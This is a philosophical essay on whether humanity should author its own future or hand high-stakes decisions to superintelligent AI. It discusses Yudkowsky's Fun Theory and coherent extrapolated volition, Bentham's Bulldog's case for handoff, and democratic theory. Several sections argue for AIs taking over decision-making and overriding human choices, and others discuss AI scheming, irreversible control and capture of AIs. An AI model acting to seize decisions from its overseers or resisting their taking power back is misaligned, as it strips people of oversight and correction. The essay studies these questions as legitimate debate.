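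Yudkowsky does not want to prevent greater minds from ever existing. It seems obvious to him that the Culture's humans should grow into Minds. Once people had grown up, they might create new people who were Minds from the start, or who did not object to having superiors. His claim is therefore about people who already exist, during the period before they have grown up. For that period, he would like any superintelligence to have no consciousness, so that it is not another character in the story. He also refuses to create, on his own authority, a being that might decide humanity's turn was over, and he says similar reasoning lies behind coherent extrapolated volition.

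One commenter pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Yudkowsky replied that a single controlling power could isolate people who grew too fast, or slow down their experience of time. This is a large concession because it means that a future in which humans grow up together and decide things may need a superintelligence to keep order among them. Another commenter made a similar point about the Culture, where the Minds protect people from would-be conquerors. Whether such a guardian would leave humans in charge depends on how it intervenes.

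### The $250 gift

*Free to Optimize* distinguishes two ways help can do harm. People may stop trying because they trust the help, as some children who inherit a hundred million dollars do. Or the help may break the connection between people's choices and what happens to them. An AI might prevent the loss of effort by lying about how reliable it was, but Yudkowsky objects that people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

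He illustrates the broken connection with an AI whose goal is for somebody to make at least $1,000,000. It knows the person well enough to forecast that they will earn $999,750 if left alone. It gives them $250, they earn the forecast amount, and they end up with exactly $1,000,000.

This person would have had the same amount of money if they had done nothing, because the AI would have forecast that and given them the whole $1,000,000. One could still say that they earned 99.975 percent of the money, but their earning it did not change how much they had.

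Now suppose a different AI gives the person $1,000,000 outright, whatever they are going to do, and then leaves them alone.

| | If the person earns $999,750 | If the person earns nothing | Difference the work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that tops up | $250 gift, $1,000,000 in total | $1,000,000 gift, $1,000,000 in total | $0 |
| AI that gives a fixed sum | $1,000,000 gift, $1,999,750 in total | $1,000,000 gift, $1,000,000 in total | $999,750 |

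An outcome counterfactually depends on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. The last column of the table measures this dependence. The AI that gives a fixed sum gives 4,000 times as much money, but it constrains the person less, because every dollar they earn is a dollar they would not otherwise have had.

One objection is that someone who stays in bed after the AI has handed over $250 and left will have only $250, so the money seems to depend on their work. Yudkowsky answers that the AI foresaw the decision and would have given $1,000,000 to someone who was going to stay in bed. He reasons the same way about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a smaller sum. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box.

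The example doesn't depend on this reasoning about Newcomb's problem, which many philosophers reject. If the AI waits until the end of the year and then makes up any shortfall, nobody has to forecast anything, and work that brings in less than $1,000,000 still makes no difference to the total.

But the AI that tops up sets only a minimum, so someone able to earn $1,200,000 would keep all of it. A civilization whose AI guaranteed a minimum could still decide how much better to make things. It would lose far more control to an AI that aimed at one particular result. Yudkowsky considers such an AI, which gives $1,000,000 so that the person ends up with exactly $1,999,750. It does the same thing as the AI that gives a fixed sum, but the person's work no longer affects the total.

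A skeptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue finds it a bit scary that a preference could depend on the details of how an AI reaches its decisions. A commenter suggested a simpler description, in which the preference depends on what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. That kind of preference is much less strange. For example, if a father lets his daughter choose her university but would have stopped her from choosing any except the one she picked, he has not really left the choice to her.

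Another commenter objected that the person's choice still matters a great deal, because one choice leads to a working life and the other to an idle one. That difference may be enough for someone who cares mainly about the work. It would not satisfy someone who wants the future to depend on human choices, because the work does not change the total.

### Rules instead of favors

Yudkowsky's remedy borrows from the law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict rulings and plan around them, even though judges might sometimes get better results by deciding each case afresh. A superintelligence could similarly improve the basic rules of the world and then let people use them as they liked. Gravity makes no exceptions, so people learned how it works and used that knowledge to build airplanes. If some powerful being did make exceptions, people would put their effort into asking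 for them.

Rules of this kind resemble the fixed gift. They might prevent fatal accidents and disease for everyone, regardless of how people would behave, but what people then built would still be up to them.

A commenter compared this to unemployment benefits, saying they would rather receive a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide what they deserve or whether the money would make them lazy. Part of this preference is a wish not to be at an official's mercy, which political philosophers call non-domination. A person could have that wish without caring about doing things for themselves.

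People can only plan around rules they understand. Another commenter worried that rules good enough to replace a helpful superintelligence would be so complicated that living under them would be like living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that the process that produces the rules can be incomprehensible as long as people can understand the rules themselves. He thinks modern legal systems fail this test almost completely, and would like one person to be able to read the entire law in a month.

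The more serious problem is who chooses the rules. One commenter wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that the AI had devised. An AI that settled whether people die, how fast minds can grow and who may create new ones would have decided much of the future before anyone else began to shape it, much as the author of a constitution that nobody can amend keeps governing after leaving office. Stable rules let individuals run their own lives, but humanity would author its own future only if people could also change the rules, which would make them less stable. Yudkowsky offers the proposal only as a lower bound on how good a solution should be.

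### Achievement and purpose

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a more general account of why it can be worth doing something that others could do for you. She argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes some product. The process is difficult if it takes a lot of effort, and competent if the person understands well enough how their actions bring about the result. Winning the lottery isn't an achievement, because it isn't difficult. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities, especially reason and the will. Climbing a mountain can therefore be worthwhile even if there is nothing useful at the top.

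If an AI arranges a splendid galaxy, people have the product but not the achievement. This supports Yudkowsky, though less than it may seem to, because people can achieve things that would have happened without them. Charles Darwin's work on natural selection was an achievement even though Alfred Russel Wallace would have published the theory if Darwin had not. The person who earned $999,750 also achieved something, even though the AI would have made up the difference.

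People could also achieve plenty in a world run by AI, such as climbing mountains, proving theorems for themselves and playing chess. A reader of Banks's later novel *Look to Windward* recalled a scene in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. The Mind says that it could, but that this takes nothing away from his work, just as helicopters take nothing away from mountaineers. Humans still play chess against one another, long after computers surpassed them. But tournaments forbid players to consult a computer, so chess players also exclude the superior mind from their competitions.

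The value of achievement does not easily explain why people should want to direct humanity's future in particular. Voting on that future is not difficult. If deciding the future of the galaxies were a great achievement, it would belong mainly to a few leaders or to humanity as a group, and most individuals would achieve more by learning something difficult, such as the violin.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Jobs disappear, and so do the reasons for much of what people do in their free time. There is less point in exercising if a pill has the same effects, or in shopping if a machine knows your taste better than you do. Bostrom thinks people in this world could have great pleasure and rich experiences but would find it harder to have a purpose. One solution is to adopt goals that include one's own effort. A golfer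 wants to hit the ball into the hole, so a machine that carried it there would be no help. Traditions and other people's wishes can also give people a reason to do something themselves.

Self-authorship is a goal of this kind, because an AI can't achieve it by making the decisions for humans. It would therefore remain as a purpose after machines had taken over everything else, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt it. If people governed themselves only to have something to do, government would be much like the Culture's good works, which Yudkowsky regards as a way of keeping people busy. It would also be more dangerous than a game like golf, since a bad decision about a galaxy could harm a great many people. A real choice would carry that danger, although the matched-outcomes case sets it aside.

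### People who would rather have the help

Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, objects to many of the laws in *31 Laws of Fun*. Her response to the law that improvements should come as pleasant surprises is a scream. Another law says that people should do things with their own brains, their own bodies, or tools they know how to build. It comes from an earlier post, *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), which praises hunter-gatherers for whittling their own flutes. Alicorn would like to play the flute now, without waiting until she gets around to whittling in her seventeenth century of life. She points out that hunter-gatherers also enjoyed music and food that other people provided. She means to try making butter one day, but is glad she doesn't have to make it whenever she wants scrambled eggs. If an AI could get her out of some difficulty and chose not to, she would resent it as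 she used to resent busywork at school.

One reader told Alicorn that she was an anomaly. Another replied that anomalous people are common and that each of the laws might make somebody scream. Alicorn concluded that anyone laying down laws of fun for everyone forever would have to do an unassailable job, and she doubted that she could.

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, answered that the laws were meant to train people to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, not for an AI to enforce. He agreed that any simple set of rules would lead to complaints like Alicorn's. His reply is a good answer to the fear that someone will impose the laws, but it also means that the laws are not evidence of what everybody wants.

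Alicorn's dissent is evidence that not everyone likes doing things the hard way, but it is much weaker evidence against a wish for self-authorship. She objects to a world in which she cannot have something because someone else believed in a law that forbade it. A person can hate whittling and still want a say in what happens to the galaxies, and people who dislike having others plan their lives may be especially likely to want that say.

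Others would give up more. A commenter on Alicorn's post disliked the treatment of the lower castes in *Brave New World* but found the upper castes' comfortable, drugged life very appealing. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* asked to go to the Culture, and told anyone whose life would lose its meaning as a result to modify themselves instead. This commenter hadn't read the novels, but other defenders of the Culture had read them closely. One argued that its citizens make friends with the Minds and don't feel overshadowed.

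Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. Evolution gave people boredom because it made them explore, but he thinks they now value novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex when using birth control. The same reasoning could apply to self-authorship. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* proposed that people evolved to want it because nearly everyone who tried to manage our ancestors' lives was selfish, and those who didn't resist ended up serving others. Even if that is how the wish arose, people could now value self-authorship for its own sake.

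But someone who regards boredom as a nuisance could ask an AI to remove it. One commenter saw no reason not to turn into pure pleasure once no suffering was left to prevent. Another asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own, since many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year.

A natural compromise is to let everyone choose how much help to have. Alicorn agreed when a commenter suggested that a utopia should let people limit their own powers but never force them to. Yudkowsky objects in *31 Laws of Fun* that being offered a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who refuses. A climber who could be on the summit in an instant may find it hard to take the climb seriously. People who felt this way would need to live where the help was unavailable, and people like Alicorn would need to live somewhere else. That might work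 for personal pursuits such as the flute or climbing, but it is harder to arrange for decisions that affect everyone.

### Whether the wish is for rank

Wanting to be the main character sounds like wanting to be important, but Yudkowsky denies that he needs to be the greatest mind in existence. He believes the universe is so large that it already contains vast numbers of minds far more impressive than his, and this doesn't trouble him. But people usually compare themselves with their neighbors, so he could still care about rank. He also says that most people dislike being overshadowed, and that having billions of human rivals already causes some of this problem. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where it was much easier to be the best at something.

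One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* thinks people mostly want status. Nobody would stand out if everybody could enhance themselves, but without enhancement the people born with the best genes would stay on top forever. The commenter proposes creating many new minds that care little about status and would sincerely admire the existing humans, and letting superintelligences run adventures in which each human is the hero.

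This proposal offers rank without authorship, so it distinguishes people who wanted admiration from people who would still mind that a superintelligence had written the plot. In the reverse case, a brilliant Mind lives next door and decides nothing, which would hurt a person's pride but leave their control intact. The $250 example doesn't depend on rank either, because a dull accounting program could make up the shortfall every year and the person's work would make just as little difference.

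Most individuals, though, can have neither rank nor control. One commenter, asked whether humans should remain the main characters, said he had no reason to care because he wouldn't be one anyway. *31 Laws of Fun* notes that members of a small band had some real control over its politics, whereas hardly anyone today could argue Congress out of a bad decision. A person who wants humanity to decide its own future must therefore care about what humans do together, even when their own part is tiny.

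### Whether others would come to share it

A critic whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin made the most important objection. Robin thought Yudkowsky's intuitions about the future differed greatly from other people's, and saw little evidence that this was because Yudkowsky had got closer to reflective equilibrium. Robin wanted arguments, not "wish lists". Yudkowsky answered that it wasn't clear what an argument for a terminal value could be, beyond sharing the mental images that bring out the preference.

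Images can correct a mistaken idea of a future, much as full information would, but only for people who have a mistaken idea of it. Readers who know the Culture novels well and still want to live in the Culture already know about the Minds.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky listed four reasons why his values might differ from other people's. He might have moved further toward reflective equilibrium, he might have made unusual mistakes, he might be an "evil mutant", or he might have arrived at an uncommon but consistent set of values. Only the first would give anyone else a reason to expect to agree with him eventually. Another commenter suggested that a childhood of science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism could have given him unusual terminal values without any mutation. The posts don't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that the preference is coherent, since someone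 can welcome superintelligence, accept rescue from disease and hope to become a greater mind, and still want the future to depend on human choices.

People's opinions on this can also change without much reflection. One LessWrong contributor planned to have an aligned AI reconfigure their brain so they wouldn't feel bored, and considered it lucky that they felt this way. A couple of years later, they wrote that being useful and having political influence were essential to their enjoyment of life, and that a future in which AI gradually took over every human skill seemed in many ways worse than sudden death.

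## The view that reflection would give the wish up: the case for handing decisions to AI

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, expects humans to make such serious mistakes in shaping the future that he thinks AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions instead. In his June 2026 essay, he says he wants these AIs to study moral questions carefully and change their minds when they find good arguments, rather than copy present human values, because he is very worried about locking in whatever people happen to believe in the 21st century.

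### Why AIs might decide better

The case for handing decisions to AI is that AIs could be more virtuous, more competent and faster than people. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, whether or not that made them good, while developers build AIs with moral aims in mind. Bentham's Bulldog therefore thinks there is much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could be. He suspects that Anthropic's Claude would already make better decisions than most presidents if it were coherent enough to hold the office. AIs could also solve problems that people find too hard, such as how to divide the resources of space without rival powers wasting them in competition. If technology starts to change very quickly, some threats may need a response before any human could work one out.

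Humans could instead keep the final decision and take advice from AIs, but he doubts that people would follow it. He says people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they do, so he expects most people to ignore a superintelligence that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. They would take the easy advice, leaving the errors they least wanted to correct. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

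Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, though, so the chess comparison fits voters who ignore advice about wild animals only if they are making a moral mistake. They may simply have different goals from the AI.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power until the AIs met six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that they are not scheming, either from good behavior when they could have misbehaved or from inspection of their inner workings.
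- They are better at philosophy than the best humans, which surveys of professional philosophers could help establish.
- They are willing to revise their values and do not want to lock them in.
- Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons.
- They are far more intelligent than people.
- They have done well at lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company, and then spent a period advising humans on high-stakes decisions.

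These conditions protect the argument from objections about present AI systems. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay, and a reader there objected that nobody should trust the moral reasoning of something that has no body and faces no risk of extinction. The author replied that he was arguing for handing over decisions only if people have guarantees. But the conditions are hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. If events move too fast for humans to make the decisions, there may also be no time for humans to spend years watching AIs run companies.

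He also points out that people already hand power to elected representatives. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that representatives' wide discretion between elections is hard to justify on grounds of equality. One could conclude either that people who accept representatives have no principled objection to handing power to AIs, or that people who care about equality should delegate less than they do now. Voters can remove a representative at the next election, but it is much less clear that they could remove a superintelligence.

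### How much self-authorship would have to be worth

Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of world. In the optimal world, AIs direct everything according to the correct values. In the compromise world, AIs give each reasonable moral view a share of influence that depends on how many people would hold it after reflection. In the unguided world, no set of values directs how people use future resources, much as none does today. He guesses that handing decisions to AIs would lead to the optimal world if there are moral facts and to the compromise world if there are none, and that human control would lead to the unguided world.

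He puts the value of the compromise world below 10 percent of the optimal world's, and that of the unguided world below 10 percent of the compromise world's. Disagreements about which lives are worth creating make these gaps look less arbitrary. On one theory, adding any happy life makes the world better, while on another, the life must be happier than some minimum. If the best way to maximize total happiness were to create huge numbers of barely happy people, the ideal future on the first theory could be worse than creating no one on the second. A civilization that got this question wrong could therefore lose almost all the value its future could have had.

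Suppose the unguided world is worth 1, the compromise world 10 and the optimal world 100. Human control is then better than the optimal world only if self-authorship adds more than 99, which is over 99 times the total value of the happiness, love, knowledge and art in the human-run future. If there are no moral facts, and handoff leads only to the compromise world, self-authorship has to be worth more than 9 times that total. Both numbers are minimums, because his guesses are upper limits.

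More generally, suppose the compromise world has a fraction *a* of the optimal world's value, and the unguided world has a fraction *b* of the compromise world's value, not counting self-authorship. Self-authorship must then be worth more than 1/(*ab*) − 1 times everything else in the unguided world to make that world better than the optimal one, and more than 1/*b* − 1 times to make it better than the compromise.

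| *a* and *b* | Needed to outweigh the optimal world | Needed to outweigh the compromise world |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 99 times | 9 times |
| 30% each | 10.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% each | 3 times | 1 time |
| 90% each | 0.23 times | 0.11 times |
| 100% each | anything above zero | anything above zero |

Someone could reasonably choose human control at 90 percent, because they would only need to value self-authorship about a quarter as much as everything else, but hardly anyone could reasonably choose it at 10 percent.

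Doubts about whether handoff would work change the result less than one might expect. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a follow-up essay by the same author, gives odds of about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Suppose, generously, that handoff has a 60 percent chance of producing the optimal world and otherwise does no better than human control. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4, so self-authorship must still be worth more than 59.4 for human control to be better. At a 10 percent chance of success, it would still have to be worth more than 9.9.

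The result changes much more if a failed handoff would be terrible. If failure were as bad as the optimal world is good, a 60 percent chance of success would give an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. At even odds it would be zero, and human control would be better even for people who saw no value in self-authorship.

Guess *b* is probably the weakest, because it depends on predicting how humans would behave with superintelligent advisers. The evidence for it is that people today seldom ask what would be best before they act, even though they could consult philosophers. That is a fair reason for pessimism, but people have never had advisers who could show them in detail what each choice would lead to. If humans with such advice reached the compromise world by themselves, and there were no moral facts, handoff would gain nothing, and even a weak preference for human control would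 be enough reason to keep it.

Some people would refuse to do this calculation, perhaps because they regard self-authorship as a right that can't be measured in units of happiness. But most people who believe in rights allow exceptions when enough is at stake, and if these guesses are right, galaxies full of conscious beings are at stake.

### Giving way and disappearing

This arithmetic addresses only whether other things outweigh the wish, not whether reflection would remove it. In the last row of the table, where the futures are equally good, even a weak wish is enough to make human control the better choice.

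*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes much closer to saying that the wish would disappear. It argues that a consistent, impartial utilitarian would have no inherent preference for a future dominated by biological humans. That is true almost by definition. The argument applies to everyone else only if reflection would turn them into utilitarians, or at least convince them that who decides doesn't matter.

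Bentham's Bulldog argues for the second of these with two examples. Few people object to denying children the vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. These examples show that ignorance weakens a claim to decide. But the cancer example is about how to reach a goal that everyone shares. Patients still decide for themselves whether another year of life is worth the side effects.

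Another of his arguments doesn't depend on the value of voting. If the best way to govern is to let people decide things for themselves, AIs that reason better than humans about morality would know this and would let them. Any real value in self-authorship would then survive the handoff, since the AIs would give the decisions back. This reply may satisfy people who mainly want the correct moral view to win. But humans would then be deciding their future with the AIs' permission, based on a judgment that humans did not make and perhaps could not overturn. Colonial subjects who receive self-government because the governor has decided it is good for them may be glad to have it and still feel that the decision shouldn't have been the governor's.

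### Whether only the quality of decisions matters

The philosopher Richard Arneson opens *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*: "things belong to people who are good for them." Arneson thinks something similar about political power. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he defines instrumentalism as the view that a society should have whichever system of government would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. He believes democracy usually passes this test in modern conditions, but that if another system did better, people would have no claim to a vote.

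Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports a similar conclusion. As Marmor explains it in *Authority Equality and Democracy*, an authority is legitimate if people are likely to do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment, which may be because it knows more or is better placed to coordinate everyone. A trustworthy superintelligence would qualify on both counts.

Instrumentalists can judge results by more than welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes a tradition, going back to Rousseau and John Stuart Mill, that values democracy for its effects on character. People who share in government learn to stand up for themselves, to listen, and to think about the common good. If AI rule made people passive, an instrumentalist would have to count that as a bad consequence. But an AI might prevent the damage by giving people other responsibilities, and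 then the instrumentalist would have no further objection.

Other philosophers think that having an equal say matters in itself. Niko Kolodny objects to undemocratic government because it makes some people the inferiors of others. Arneson reads him as objecting to relations in which some people have more power or authority than others and are not firmly disposed to refrain from using it on the ground that this would wrong those with less. On this view, equal influence over political decisions makes such relations less harmful when people cannot escape them.

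Arneson replies that democracy may not be the best way to make people equals. He imagines a leader who has no rivals and uses this power to keep everyone else on equal terms. He contrasts this with a society like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, supposing that a stable Protestant majority passed laws that subordinated Catholics. The Catholics could vote, speak and organize, but they lived under a rigid hierarchy. This seems right, but it shows only that equal votes are not enough for equality. Kolodny could still object that the leader is superior to everyone else.

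It is hard to tell what Kolodny's view implies about AI. Arneson notes that Kolodny's ideal does not require anyone to have influence, only that nobody has more than anyone else. If a random process that no citizen controlled settled every political question, nobody would have any influence, so nobody would be anyone's inferior. An AI that ruled over all humans alike might be acceptable for the same reason, if it were more like a mechanism than a person. But people who argue for handing decisions to AI usually treat AIs as persons, with interests and perhaps rights. One AI person who ruled everybody would be a superior of the kind Kolodny objects to. Billions of AI citizens with one vote each would not be, even if they outvoted humans on everything. So the ideal gives people a reason to reject rule by a single AI person, but no reason to insist that humans should decide.

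Thomas Christiano's argument is harder to reconcile with handoff. People disagree about justice, and each of them tends to see things from their own position. Christiano concludes that a society can treat people's interests as equally important, in a way everyone can see, only by giving each person an equal say. A superintelligence might be free of the biases that make this necessary. But if its reasoning were too complicated for people to follow, they would have to take it on trust that it had weighed their interests equally, even if it had done so perfectly. This argument also supports votes for digital minds if they have interests, so, like Kolodny's, it defends a say for everyone rather than rule by humans.

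Valentini thinks that whether democracy is valuable for its own sake depends on the circumstances in which it operates, and that in existing circumstances the reasons to support it are mainly intrinsic. If so, a person could be right to value an equal say for its own sake today and right to stop valuing it once a reliable moral expert existed.

A reader posted a critique of the essay, produced with an AI, in the comments. Its general complaint is that the essay only asserts that the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. This is fair, since Bentham's Bulldog says that he cannot discuss the literature in detail and merely finds the instrumental view plausible. Personal decisions suggest that most people do not accept the view as a general rule. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* points out that if we should let an AI decide because its judgment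 is better, it is unclear why it should not also choose your job. Anyone who would refuse to let it do so thinks that making a decision yourself sometimes matters apart from the result.

They might think differently about politics. Another reader on Forethought's site observed that most humans already have almost no political power and still run their own lives, and that they might be freer under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius" than they are now. That should reassure people who want control of their own lives, but not those who want humanity to decide its own future.

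### Results that people would not like

AIs that reason well about morality might reach conclusions that horrify people. Philosophers distinguish between caring about particular good things, such as forests, and caring about whatever turns out to be good. An environmentalist may want to save the forests even if told that something else is objectively better.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that human values will change beyond recognition anyway unless someone locks them in, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. He adds that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more and, like the full-information theorists, gives the example of a poisoned drink. But the AI-written critique notes that learning about the poison does not change the drinker's goal of staying alive. Moral reflection might change the goal itself, and the environmentalist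 can ask why they should serve a goal they don't yet have.

In a September 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's podcast, the author said he leans toward telling the AIs to do what is objectively good, not what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge in the end. If he is right, telling the AIs to do what humans would want on reflection would lose little, and people who doubt that there are moral facts could accept that instruction more easily.

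He also offers the compromise in which humans keep the solar system. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside it. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, and that humans kept one millionth of all resources and used them no better than in the unguided world. On the figures above, the loss would be 99 millionths of the value of an unguided world. Even a very faint wish for self-authorship would justify that loss, so the same arithmetic supports human control of the solar system, though it counts against human control of the galaxies.

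People who mainly care about Earth would get nearly everything they wanted. Those who want humanity to set the main course of the future would not, because humans would govern only themselves while the AIs decided what to do with the galaxies and which minds to create there. Humans might also hate what the AIs did. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people could be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be creating vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

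### Capture, verification and taking power back

One reader thought the proposal catastrophically wrong for a different reason: states and companies can rewrite an AI's mind in a way nobody can rewrite a human's. The reader argued that if AIs ran every institution, whoever gained control of the AIs would control them all at once, and that if AIs had votes, their owners could create millions of loyal voters. The author replied on Forethought's site that AIs controlled by a corporation would presumably not be virtuous. The reader answered that a corporation could build virtuous AIs to encourage people to hand over decisions, then take control of the AIs.

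The essay suggests guarding against this by giving the work to an international project or requiring leading AIs from rival companies to agree on any plan. The reader doubted this would help, since it would take only a few conspirators. In November 2026, Stefan Torges of Forethought likewise warned that unconstrained control over powerful enough AI could let one person or a small group take over.

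This objection does not require believing that democracy has intrinsic value. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg defends democratic institutions purely for their results, and thinks that appeals to their intrinsic value help their critics. His argument supports wanting human control only as a means to those results.

Checking the AIs' moral judgment is harder than checking how well they play chess. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, ignoring whether they reach the expected answers. The best of these AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. He concedes that the process might never settle anything, because the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers. Moorhouse was skeptical that AIs could evaluate one another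 as well as the plan requires.

The researcher Carl Shulman proposed another plan. Developers would train AIs with different rules for forming beliefs, find out which rules work best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust the AIs with the best rules to answer ethical questions. The plan fails if ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions, as its supporter admits.

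Aiming for the compromise world would avoid the need for moral truth, but the AIs would still have to know what people value. A commenter on the essay said that people kept telling him why he had voted for Brexit, and that they were all wrong. He didn't see how even a superintelligence could work out his values from that vote.

If nobody can be sure beforehand, it seems wise to let humans change their minds. The Forethought interview discussed whether a handoff should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Both options have serious drawbacks. If voters could take power back, they would be most likely to do so when the AIs made an unpopular moral decision, and the case for handoff depends heavily on those decisions. An irreversible handoff would leave voters stuck with the AIs' mistakes.

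If handoff comes early, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, the essay favors making it reversible. It also denies that human control is the safer starting point, because humans have locked in harmful institutions too, and power could in principle pass in either direction. But humans who hold power can give it to AIs later, while a superintelligence that holds power would return it only if it were willing to, so a legal right to take power back would be worth little unless the superintelligence chose to respect it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, speaking on the podcast Clearer Thinking, compared humans controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors.

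## The view that people must do the reflecting themselves: extrapolated volition and its limits

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for a superintelligent AI that would work out what people would decide if they could think longer and better than they can now. Such an AI would not need moral views of its own. Every judgment would come from human minds, so the proposal seems to offer the competence of handing decisions to a superintelligence without humanity giving up authorship of its future.

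Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates "volition" with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B. A friend who knows this could tell Fred, let him look inside the boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond to box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Fred gets the diamond in most of these cases, but he does more of the choosing in some than in others. If the friend would have moved the diamond to whichever box Fred asked for, Fred's choice made no difference, just as a person's work makes no difference to their income if an AI tops up their earnings to $1,000,000.

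### What the AI would extrapolate

The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want under four conditions:

- They know more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was.
- They think faster or better. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the AI would not count his decision to kill.
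- They have grown up farther together. People's views develop through contact with others, so the AI should not model each person as if they lived alone in a padded cell.

The AI acts only on wishes that a person would predictably have and that different people share. The extrapolated people also have a say in the procedure, including which of their desires it counts, and can replace it altogether.

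Yudkowsky describes three things that make an extrapolation less reliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as when someone would reject a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

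Strong and settled wishes count for more than weak or muddled ones, so a muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might not outweigh a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging people to fill their lives with them.

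### Putting the wish through the procedure

Suppose 60 percent of extrapolated people mildly prefer to let an AI run the world because it would save trouble. Their preference is muddled, since they would also be indignant whenever the AI did something without asking them. Another 10 percent strongly want humans to decide, and 30 percent don't care.

Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing these groups. If a group's weight is its size multiplied by the strength of its preference, the 10 percent balance the 60 percent when they care six times as much per person. If muddle halves the majority's weight, the 10 percent need to care only three times as much.

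A balance means that humanity has no coherent wish for AI rule, not that the 10 percent have won the argument. The AI therefore doesn't act on such a wish. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI is supposed to leave options open and wait for people to decide, which is what the 10 percent wanted.

If instead 60 percent vaguely want human control and 10 percent strongly want a handoff, the two groups may again cancel out, and humans go on deciding. So the wish for self-authorship can prevail even if it is neither common nor strong, as long as people do not largely agree on the opposite.

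The rule that favors "no" gives the wish only limited help. It requires little agreement only when people want to avoid a narrow range of futures, and "Don't let an AI decide for us" excludes a wide range, because an AI could decide the large questions in very many ways. Supporters of a handoff could also phrase their view as a "no", such as "don't let humans waste the galaxies".

The wish's advantage might not last, either. Two days after reaching this version of the theory, Yudkowsky decided he had confused two purposes CEV could serve. It could be an "initial dynamic", which only has to find out what system people would want next, or a "Nice Place to Live", which people would live under for some time. He now thought the rules about agreement belonged mainly to the second. If the initial dynamic required compromise on everything, people could hardly ever remove that requirement, because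 removing it would also take compromise.

Strong enough agreement among people's extrapolated selves could therefore change any part of the arrangement, including the rule that humans decide the matters they disagree on. If nearly everyone's extrapolated self came to see self-authorship as vanity, the AI could set up a successor that never consulted anyone again.

### How much of the wish the proposal already includes

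One of Yudkowsky's stated aims for CEV is to keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny, so he did not mean it to be neutral about who runs the world. He counts it as an advantage that people never hand their destiny to "an external god". He guesses that people would want the AI to provide "emergency first aid" rather than decide their futures for them.

He also expects a gradual change to direct voting. People's present decisions already carry some weight in their extrapolated volition, but the AI may override a decision that they would later regret with horror. As people grow wiser, they make fewer such decisions, until they vote for what they would want on reflection.

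The difficulty is that the AI's model determines when people are ready. Someone who has thought for years and still disagrees with their extrapolated self would remain under a kind of guardianship. Yudkowsky would not accept this between humans. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because human helpers predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He allows an AI more latitude because it need not have these faults. But this makes Fred's final say depend on how unreliable his helpers are, and that reason for deferring to him disappears in the matched-outcomes case, where the AI is trustworthy.

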